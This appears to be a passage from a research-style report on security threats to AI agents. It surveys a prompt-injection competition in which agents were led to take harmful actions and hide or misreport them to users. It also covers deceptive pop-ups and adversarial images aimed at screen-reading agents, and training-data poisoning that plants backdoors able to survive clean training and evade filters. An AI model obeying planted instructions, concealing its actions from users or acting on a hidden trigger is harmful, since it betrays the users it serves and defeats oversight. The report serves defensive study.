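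In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The attack had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, and some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. Seven scenarios used only the program, so they didn't test whether the attack was hidden, and two used only the language model.

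Because of the concealment requirement, the published rates are lower than the rates at which agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final response, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed that check, so its reported rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. The true rate may be higher still, since participants had little reason to submit an attack that the agent had reported to the user.

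Which number matters depends on whether the user can undo the agent's actions. If the agent reports that it marked an email as read, the user can reverse the change, but a report that it sent a private file to a stranger comes too late to prevent the disclosure.

Among Anthropic's models, the more resistant ones also left a smaller share of their harmful actions unreported: 41.9% for Haiku 4.5, 37.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, however, was more resistant overall than Nova 1 Premier but left a larger share unreported (37.8% against 33.2%). A developer therefore can't assume that a model which rarely follows planted instructions will also tell the user when it does.

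### Tool use, computer use and coding

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used text-based tools.

| Setting | Scenarios designed | Attempts that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

The confidence intervals are narrow because there were so many attempts. They don't show how much the rates would change with different scenarios, which could be a lot for computer use because it had only eight. The models tested also differed slightly across the three settings, since DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign 70B could not be included in the computer use scenarios. At least two of these were fairly easy to attack, so leaving them out probably made computer use look somewhat safer.

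The order also differs between models. Dziemian and colleagues write that attacks succeeded most often in tool use for every model except Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in tool use. But their figures also show a much larger exception in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. When choosing a model for an agent that operates a screen, that model's own computer-use result is a better guide than the average.

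The low rate for coding may be related to how the organizers built the scenarios. They based the coding conversations on records of real coding agents at work, but had another language model generate some of the tool results in the tool use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic conversations were closer to what the models had seen in safety training. If so, the tool use rate of 4.82% may be partly due to artificial test conditions, and real tool-using agents may be safer than that. The competition's results can't confirm this, because no scenario appeared in both a realistic and a simulated version.

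### Whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker often doesn't know which model an agent uses, so it matters whether attacks transfer from one model to another. To test this, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, taking at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these against the original 13 models and two new ones, skipping image-based attacks on models that don't accept images.

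The attacks succeeded most often against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, at 53%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% for its successor Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% for Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than the competition rates because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. For each model, the set also includes attacks that had succeeded against that same model in the competition. These account for at least 22 of the about 67 successes against Opus 4.5.

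Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The set's 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had broken a more resistant model generally worked better on other models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks.

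The choice of scenarios could explain part of this. All 44 attacks came from the minority of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 had failed, and some of those may be easy to attack whatever the model. The Qwen3 VL attacks came from a wider range, including scenarios where no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which both models had failed. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which would make transfer look more common than it would be for attackers working alone.

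One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, the largest such group, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This is strong evidence that a patient attacker can reuse material across products with little adaptation. But filtering out one style of attack would not have helped much. The researchers sorted all attempts into 27 broad strategies, and the most successful one worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% overall.

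An attack can also fail on a model where it worked before. More than half of the attacks that had succeeded against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models worked again on the same model, but many did not. The competition ran each attack only once per model, so some of the attacks it recorded as failures would probably have worked on a second try.

### Why the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Before writing an attack, their participants could read the whole conversation and see which tools the agent had already used. They also knew exactly which action the agent had to take, including the details of the tool call. A real attacker would usually have to discover or guess all of this. For example, someone who wants an assistant to hide a particular email first has to learn that the email exists.

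The competition also guaranteed that the agent would read the attack, so r was 1 in the formula above. Real attackers can't count on that. The organizers asked AI companies to turn off any filters they normally run to detect attacks, because they wanted to measure the models alone. Most of the models also ran with extended thinking disabled, to make the comparison fairer to models without it. In the transfer test, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it, so thinking may have helped slightly, though other models may behave differently.

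The rates are an upper bound only with respect to what the attacker knows and can reach. Several features of the competition lower the rates. The average includes beginners as well as experts, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An organized group of only such people would presumably do better. Participants also had to achieve one prescribed goal, usually without leaving a trace, while a criminal might accept any of several outcomes and not mind if the victim found out. Finally, each attack had a single turn, so the competition could not measure attacks that build up over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues leave those for future work and note that such attacks have had some success elsewhere.

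The rates therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many incidents a company will have. They are better evidence that the problem was general, since none of the 13 models resisted every attack that a few hundred people tried in three weeks. Dziemian and colleagues add that even a low rate matters when an agent handles thousands of outside documents a day.

### Newer models and newer versions of the test

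The competition's models date from 2025, and developers have since released much more resistant ones. Gray Swan has held further rounds and turned successful attacks into new benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results on 1,810 attacks from rounds held in the first half of 2026, covering all three settings. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model itself.

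Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition measure different things. Gemini's rate is the share of single attempts that succeeded when people were writing new attacks, while Astra's is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries with a fixed set of old attacks.

| Version of the test | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live competition, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5 | All attempts | 0.5% |
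| Live competition, 37 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All attempts | 8.5% |
| Replay of 2,679 attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | One run per attack | 2.5% |
| Replay of 1,810 attacks, early 2026 rounds | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Replay of 1,810 attacks, early 2026 rounds | GPT-6 Astra | At least one success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in both the live competition and the replay, which used only attacks that had already worked against at least one model. Attacks succeeded against it five times as often in the replay, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Astra can safely be compared only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which faced the same 1,810 attacks, and Astra did about three times better.

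OpenAI's internal tests show a bigger improvement. The share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell by a factor of 18. These tests count single responses rather than runs of 15 attempts, which could explain part of the difference from Gray Swan's result. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both Astra's training and the internal tests. A model is likely to do best against the kind of attack it was trained against, so the attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's competitions are probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

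OpenAI also tested direct injections, which Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. For GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, Cross gives 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. The direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so the indirect set may be harder. But indirect injection may also be harder to resist in general. When a user contradicts the operator, the model can apply a rule that the operator's instructions come first, but outside content often contains instructions that the agent should follow. For example, a coding agent asked to install a program has to read the installation guide and do what it recommends, and the model must work out which of the guide's instructions serve the user's request.

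Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is harder to assess. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model, and Fable adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards mainly address dangerous requests. A stranger's instruction to forward a private email involves neither subject, so ignoring it requires a different kind of protection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems in its contents. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the previous version, says that robustness against indirect injection had improved. An improvement over an earlier Claude model doesn't show whether Fable is more or less resistant than Astra. Comparing the two would require testing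 both against the same 1,810 attacks, with the same number of attempts, and stating which safeguards were on in each test.

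## Manipulated screens and image files

Agents that operate a computer by screenshot take in whatever is on the screen, so a stranger can send them input through an advertisement, a product photo or a picture in a social media feed.

A screenshot is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. At every step the harness takes a screenshot, usually resizes it to suit the model, and adds it to the context. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), a study of distracting interface elements, uses screenshots of 1280 × 720 pixels for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about 2.8 million numbers each. The model converts the image into tokens, processes them together with the text, and outputs an action. The agents in *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of media-editing tasks, can click, type, scroll and drag, among other actions. Some models specify a click by its coordinates.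 In other agents, a screen parser first draws numbered boxes around buttons and links, and the model outputs the number of the box to click.

A screenshot does not record who supplied which pixels. The user's spreadsheet and a stranger's advertisement appear in the same image, so screenshots mix trusted and untrusted material just as text does.

An attacker can put readable content on the screen, such as a deceptive pop-up, or alter an image in ways that a person won't notice but that change the model's output. The attacker usually needs to know a great deal about the model to make these invisible changes, but little to use a pop-up.

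### Deceptive pop-ups

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, in which agents running on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, encountered pop-ups during 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up at 86% of the steps where one appeared, and their task success rate fell by 47%. The clicks did nothing in the test, but clicking an attacker's pop-up could lead to malware.

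The attacker in the main test knew the user's request, where the pop-up would appear and how the agent worked. Someone who buys an advertising slot would know much less, so Zhang and colleagues varied what the pop-up said, using GPT-4-Turbo for the desktop tasks and GPT-4o for the web tasks.

| Text in the pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, numbered elements | Web, numbered elements |
|---|---|---|---|
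| Summary of the user's real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request, based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| None | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The agents almost never clicked a blank box, so the text caused the clicks. The attack is therefore an indirect prompt injection delivered as an image. The virus alert required no knowledge of the user, yet against the agent that had only screenshots, it worked nearly as well as text based on the user's real request.

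The paper concludes that the attacker hardly needs to know the pop-up's position. That seems right for agents with numbered elements, but the screenshot-only agent's click rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3% when the pop-up's text left out its coordinates. Shrinking the pop-up by half made little difference (87.4%). An attack that relies on text should still work after resizing and compression as long as the text stays readable.

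These click rates are per step, and an agent takes many steps in each task. In one variant, the agent received a warning at every step and clicked at only 10.4% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks.

The 2024 models are long out of date, and the test may have been too harsh even then. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) points out that the pop-ups in earlier tests often could not be closed. Its own pop-ups fit the task on screen and have two buttons, both of which close the window. An attack counts as successful only if the agent clicks the button that accepts the misleading content.

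Newer models seem better at ignoring interruptions. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 was robust to pop-ups and banners, while the older GPT-4o often clicked them. But GPT-5.1 consistently failed to detect redirection to another domain or a price that changed during the task, so resistance to pop-ups is weak evidence of resistance to deceptive pages in general. In the public competition described earlier, attackers still succeeded in 3.13% of computer-use attempts.

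### Changes too small to see

Let x be the original image, written as a list of color values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let d be the list of changes the attacker makes. The model receives x + d. The usual limit on the attacker is

max |dᵢ| ≤ e

where i runs over every color value in the image. Mathematicians write this as ‖d‖∞ ≤ e. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, so that x + d is still a valid image. If e is 8/255, a color value of 128 on the original scale can move only to somewhere between 120 and 136.

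The bound limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. A patch of 900 × 900 pixels contains 2.43 million color values, and the attacker may change all of them. If, for illustration, each change raises the model's score for a given wrong answer by one millionth, together they raise it by 2.43, which could be enough to change the output.

Published attacks on screen-reading agents use bounds from 8/255 to 25/255. The bound only approximates invisibility, since people may notice a faint texture on a plain background that they would miss in a busy photograph. Seip and Hein (2026) chose 8/255 in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* and expect people to either notice nothing or think the image is low quality.

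### Why knowledge of the model matters

A white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters, can calculate how each color value in an image affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the responses, which is a slow way to search through millions of values.

Attackers who use text often don't need white-box access to the model's parameters, because they can write a plausible instruction and see whether it works. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that only 9 of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks assumed white-box access, whereas all four experiments described below did.

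Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters of their leading models. To attack one of these models with an altered image, someone can make the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. If such images rarely transfer, the threat falls mainly on agents built from open models, which are still a large group. Seip and Hein note that several capable open models are licensed for commercial use, and that companies build their own agents on them. An attacker can download such a model, study it in private, and then upload one image to a website that the victim's agent will visit.

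### Experiments on agents that read screens

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, in either the desktop wallpaper or a social media post. They tried to make agents running on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models output one of two short malicious programs, one to open an explicit website and the other to overload the computer. An attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the chosen program exactly.

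An image made for one request and one screen always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but it never worked on a different screen. Images made using 12 requests and 12 screens at once worked on new requests and new screens 75% to 100% of the time. Replacing the screen parser with one the attacker had not prepared for lowered the success rate to between 24% and 98%, depending on the target program, the setting and the randomness of the model's output.

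Seip and Hein gave the attacker less control. A dishonest seller could alter one product photo in a mock online shop, but could not choose its position or the four products shown beside it. The seller knew the model and the general layout of the page. Agents picked the seller's product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% when the photo was unaltered. The models included Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, which can both operate a computer.

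*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li et al., 2026) also altered a single image but measured what the browser did. The attacker knew the agent's code as well as its model. The agent clicked the attacker's item in 91.9% of 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test shop. The researchers used only tasks in which the agent had chosen something else before the image was altered, so none of these clicks would have happened anyway.

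That average is for page layouts the attacker had used to make the image. On new layouts, the attack's success rate against one of the agents fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. The bound had a larger effect, with the success rate on shopping tasks rising from 73.2% at 8/255 to 93.8% at 16/255. In the same agent, 86.9% of runs completed the purchase or booking the attacker wanted, so the agent rarely corrected the mistake later.

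*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) assumed the most powerful attacker, who could alter the entire screenshot and knew the user's instruction. Few real attackers are in that position, so the experiment mostly shows how fragile the models are. It tested OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that specialize in finding where to click. The attack made them click outside the correct area about three-quarters of the time, but steering the click into a chosen area was harder.

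| Study | Attacker controls | Bound e | Success on the model attacked | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | A patch of the screen | 25/255 | 75–100% on new requests and screens | 0% on another Llama 3.2 model |
| Seip and Hein | One product photo | 8/255 | 83.7% | Carried over to fine-tuned versions |
| Han and colleagues | One image on a page | 16/255 | 91.9% | 81–94% on close relatives, 4.5–24% on other families |
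| Ran and Zhao, chosen area | The whole screenshot | 16/255 | 45% and 63% | 3% and 9% |

Manipulated images transferred well between some closely related models but poorly between model families. The zero in the table is surprising because Aichberger and colleagues designed that image to work on three Llama 3.2 models at once, yet it failed on the fourth. One likely reason is that their agent had to reproduce a whole program word for word, whereas an online shopping agent only has to pick one item from a short list.

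Evidence about the latest closed models is much more limited. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a transfer test on models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In this test, the models only describe an image, and an attack counts as successful if GPT-4o judges the description similar enough to that of a target image. A model that describes an image wrongly may still click in the right place. When Han and colleagues retested two earlier image attacks by measuring what the browser did, neither had an average success rate above 17.4%.

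### Resizing and compression

Small changes to pixels are easy to damage. Resizing blends neighboring pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller. The images made by Aichberger and colleagues survived resizing, but the researchers had allowed for it. The paper suggests recompression and blurring as defenses but does not measure their effect.

Han and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered their success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%, and blurring lowered it to 82.5%. The effect was far larger for Ran and Zhao, who could steer the click into the chosen area only 2% to 5% of the time after compression or blurring. This could be partly because hitting a particular area of the screen may require a more precise change to the model's output than picking one of a few labeled items.

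Neither result shows that compression is a dependable defense. Ran and Zhao did not let their attacker prepare for it. Compression also makes agents less useful to honest users. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, agents with compression completed only 89.3% of the tasks they had previously completed without an attack.

### What makes the channel digital

In all these attacks, the altered image reaches the model as data. The attacker chooses the color value of every pixel, and the model receives those values exactly or after processing that the attacker can often predict. The camera, lighting and viewing angle don't alter the values, as they would if the image were printed and photographed.

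The attacker can also test an image on a private copy of the agent before using it. Making the image takes computing power (the one for three Llama models needed about 74,000 rounds of adjustment), but testing it and uploading it again take almost no effort. If the attack fails, the victim may never know that anyone tried.

An attacker has less control over an image when a website processes uploads. To avoid exposing real customers, Han and colleagues swapped their images in locally, inside the agent's browser, rather than uploading them to the public websites. The images therefore skipped any compression or resizing that the sites apply to uploads. For a shop that compresses its sellers' photos, the 75.2% measured after JPEG compression is probably a better guide than the headline figure of 91.9%.

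## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

The attacks described so far reach an agent while it is working. An attacker can also act months earlier, by tampering with the training data for the agent's model or with the model itself. Planting training data to change a model's later behavior is one form of data poisoning (the other targets what a finished agent stores or retrieves). Attackers usually poison training data to create a backdoor in the model.

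### How outside data gets into a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on far fewer examples of the behavior they want. For agents, these are often recorded sessions in which a person or another agent completes a task step by step. Many developers skip pretraining and download the parameters, or weights, of an existing model.

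Outsiders can contribute to poisoning at every stage of a model's development. Anyone can publish text on the web, a data vendor can supply bad fine-tuning examples, and whoever publishes a set of weights has had complete control over them. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

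An attacker can poison an agent's training data without access to the dataset. Developers may train a model on recordings of an existing agent browsing websites, and one of those sites may contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted by the attacker. If the agent follows it, the recording presents the attacker's action as an example to imitate, and the model trained on it can learn that behavior permanently. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this environment poisoning.

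Text on the web does not automatically end up in a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for text posted in public comment sections. They multiplied the probability that a page has comments, the probability that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the probability that the page then passes the developer's filters:

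0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would therefore have to start from about 186,000 pages, most of which don't accept comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages rather than posting on real sites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam defenses that a saved page doesn't reveal. The estimate also relies on one published set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter. They ruled out advertisements as a way to insert poisoned text because ad text loads separately and is missing from the saved pages.

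### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Training makes a model more likely to produce the outputs in its training examples. The poisoned examples reliably pair the trigger with the attacker's action, and the other examples don't contain the trigger. The two sets of examples therefore don't conflict, and the model can learn to take the attacker's action when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.

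A test can reveal the backdoor only if the trigger appears in its inputs. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Larger tests of the same kind hardly help, because the attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by accident.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compared poisoned models with a clean one, all with 4 billion parameters. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command.

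Training on poisoned data can improve an agent's task performance. In one experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, an agent's success rate on shopping-service tasks rose from 23% to 44% after training on poisoned sessions, because the rest of the data was useful. A developer who checked only task performance would have seen an improvement and no sign of the poisoning.

Planting a backdoor can also damage a model's performance enough to show up in ordinary tests. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted one in a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the share of software problems it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. Anyone who knew the original model's score would have noticed the drop. A sudden drop is therefore a reason to investigate, though good test results are only weak evidence that a model is clean.

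### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest published experiment on pretraining poisoning, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

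The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains that this behavior is easy to measure and shows up directly after pretraining, whereas other backdoor behaviors, such as writing insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

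The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share more than 20 times smaller.

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the model with 13 billion parameters, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The number would rise with the amount of training data, so larger datasets seemed to offer some protection. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, that protection disappears, and a larger dataset also gives the attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning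 from fewer examples.

Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the team resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

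The 250-document result applies to one simple behavior, in models far smaller than today's leading ones. The pretraining experiments did not test harmful or complicated behavior, or whether a backdoor survives the safety training that developers carry out before release. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Anthropic adds that getting any particular document into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues studied averaged fewer than 40 words, so the two papers together do not show that 250 comments can backdoor a model.

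### Backdoors in agents

A backdoored agent can run a command or send away a file, not just produce bad text as a backdoored chatbot does. In *BadAgent*, one of the first experiments on agents, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small models for operating-system, web-browsing and shopping tasks. They put triggers either in the user's request or in something the agent would encounter, such as a web page. The agents took the attacker's action at least 85% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The experiment needed no more than 500 poisoned examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main tests, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, and few attackers could supply that much of a developer's data.

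Later experiments used much smaller shares of poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on poisoned sessions in which the trigger led to a leak of user data. In the tool-use tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced leaks about 1% of the time, but 100 examples, or 2.5% of the data, produced leaks 97% of the time. Because the rise is so steep, removing only some of the poisoned examples might give a developer almost no protection or almost complete protection, depending on how many there were to begin with.

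Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent run a program from the attacker's server. They tried two triggers: a rare string that someone would have to plant where the agent would read it, and an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name.

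| Study | Where the poison entered | Trigger | Share poisoned | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (BadAgent) | Fine-tuning examples | Text in the request, or an item on a page | 50% | 85–100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Recorded sessions | Text in a tool call | 2.5% | 97% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Recorded sessions | Hidden element on a page | 1% | 99% |
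| Boisvert and colleagues, environment poisoning | Tools and pages used while recording | The planted instruction itself | 5% (tools), 2.3% (web) | 100% (tools), 92% (web) |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Pretraining text | Ordinary file path | 0.1% | 92.7% within 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Pretraining text | Rare string | 0.1% | 10.5% within 32 tries |

In the last two rows, a prompt counts as broken if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so those rows aren't comparable with the others. For the file path, the average rate for a single try could be anywhere from about 8% to just under 93%.

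The 0.1% share in this experiment came to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, about as much text as the 250 long ones in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run, and the agent had been through further training that the gibberish models had not. Still, it suggests that making an agent take a specific harmful action is considerably harder than making a model produce nonsense.

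### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A developer who unknowingly starts from a poisoned model will usually train it further on clean data, which sometimes greatly weakens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues started with coding models that leaked a file of credentials every time a code comment contained a trigger. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters leaked the file in 8%, 20% and 7% of cases, respectively.

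The developer then used reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. The rates barely changed, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Boisvert and colleagues had found the same with a different agent, whose task success rose from 35% to 45% while the backdoor kept working more than 99% of the time. This is expected, because the trigger never appears in the clean tasks, so the agent never takes the attacker's action during training and never loses reward for it.

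Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either. In other tests by Boisvert and colleagues, backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. The two teams used different models, tasks and training data, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can raise the success rate well above 20% by preparing a model to withstand later training. One such model with 7 billion parameters still leaked the file in 76% of cases after both stages.

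The evidence conflicts on whether the effects of poisoning persist more in larger models after further training. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, after clean training, the file-path trigger worked within 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they used poisoned text to make models favor one company over its competitor. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

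These were different kinds of poisoning, which may explain the disagreement. A general preference for a company needs no trigger, so it can affect the model's answers in ordinary conversations, where fine-tuning might change it. A backdoor that isn't triggered during fine-tuning gives the training little to correct. If that is right, the more worrying trend applies to agents, but neither team tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

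### Looking for poison and checking where data came from

Developers can search the training data, examine the finished model or keep records of where everything came from.

Searching training data for poisoned examples has worked poorly. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned sessions through four models designed to flag unsafe content. When the poison was inserted directly, none caught more than 8% of it, and one wrongly flagged about half of the clean tool-use data. The best result was on web sessions poisoned through the environment, where one filter caught 69% with no false alarms. That still left more than 370 poisoned examples, and in the team's earlier test about 225 were enough for a backdoor to start working. The filters look for content that is harmful in itself, and a call to an unfamiliar logging service may look like routine office work.

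Examining the model requires access to its weights, which people who rent a closed model don't have. Microsoft (2026) published research in February on detecting backdoors in open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the resulting scanner relies on three signs of how triggers affect a model's internal behavior, and Microsoft reports a low rate of false alarms. Another method, which Boisvert and colleagues tested on their own agents, raised too many false alarms to be useful. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all harmless web tasks.

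*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a method that identifies part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights, without running the model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the two models tested were tiny by current standards, and the method was less reliable when the attacker had trained the model to evade it. As with prompt injection, a perfect result against attackers who aren't trying to hide is weak evidence that a method will work against those who are.

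A backdoor may be hard to remove even after it has been found. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch languages. The parts of these models that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with the parts that normally represent the output language. Deleting the parts that respond to the trigger could therefore damage the models' ordinary use of that language.

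Provenance records can establish only where a model or dataset came from. A digital signature can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but a publisher can also sign a backdoored model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, concludes that signatures and similar records improve transparency without establishing that a model behaves safely. They are most useful after a problem is discovered, when a developer needs to know which models used a certain dataset. Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance earlier, by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, but they did not measure how much poisoned data this would keep out.

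Standard tests for comparing such defenses are also scarce. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) introduces a backdoor benchmark for agents, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes one for language models. The survey, which reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026, therefore slightly overstates the gap when it reports no benchmark that evaluates threats hidden in training data or weights. Still, most published comparisons available to a company choosing a model today don't list backdoor results alongside prompt injection scores.

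### Who could carry out such an attack, and against whom

Ways of compromising a model differ in how much control they give the attacker. Someone who posts text on the web needs no special access but can't choose which developers will collect it. They must wait for a developer to gather the data, train a model and release it, and they can't easily tell whether the attack is working or correct a mistake. Someone who poisons recorded sessions has to know or guess which sites and tools a developer's agents will use. The publisher of a backdoored model has the most control and can test the backdoor before release, but has to persuade people to use the model.

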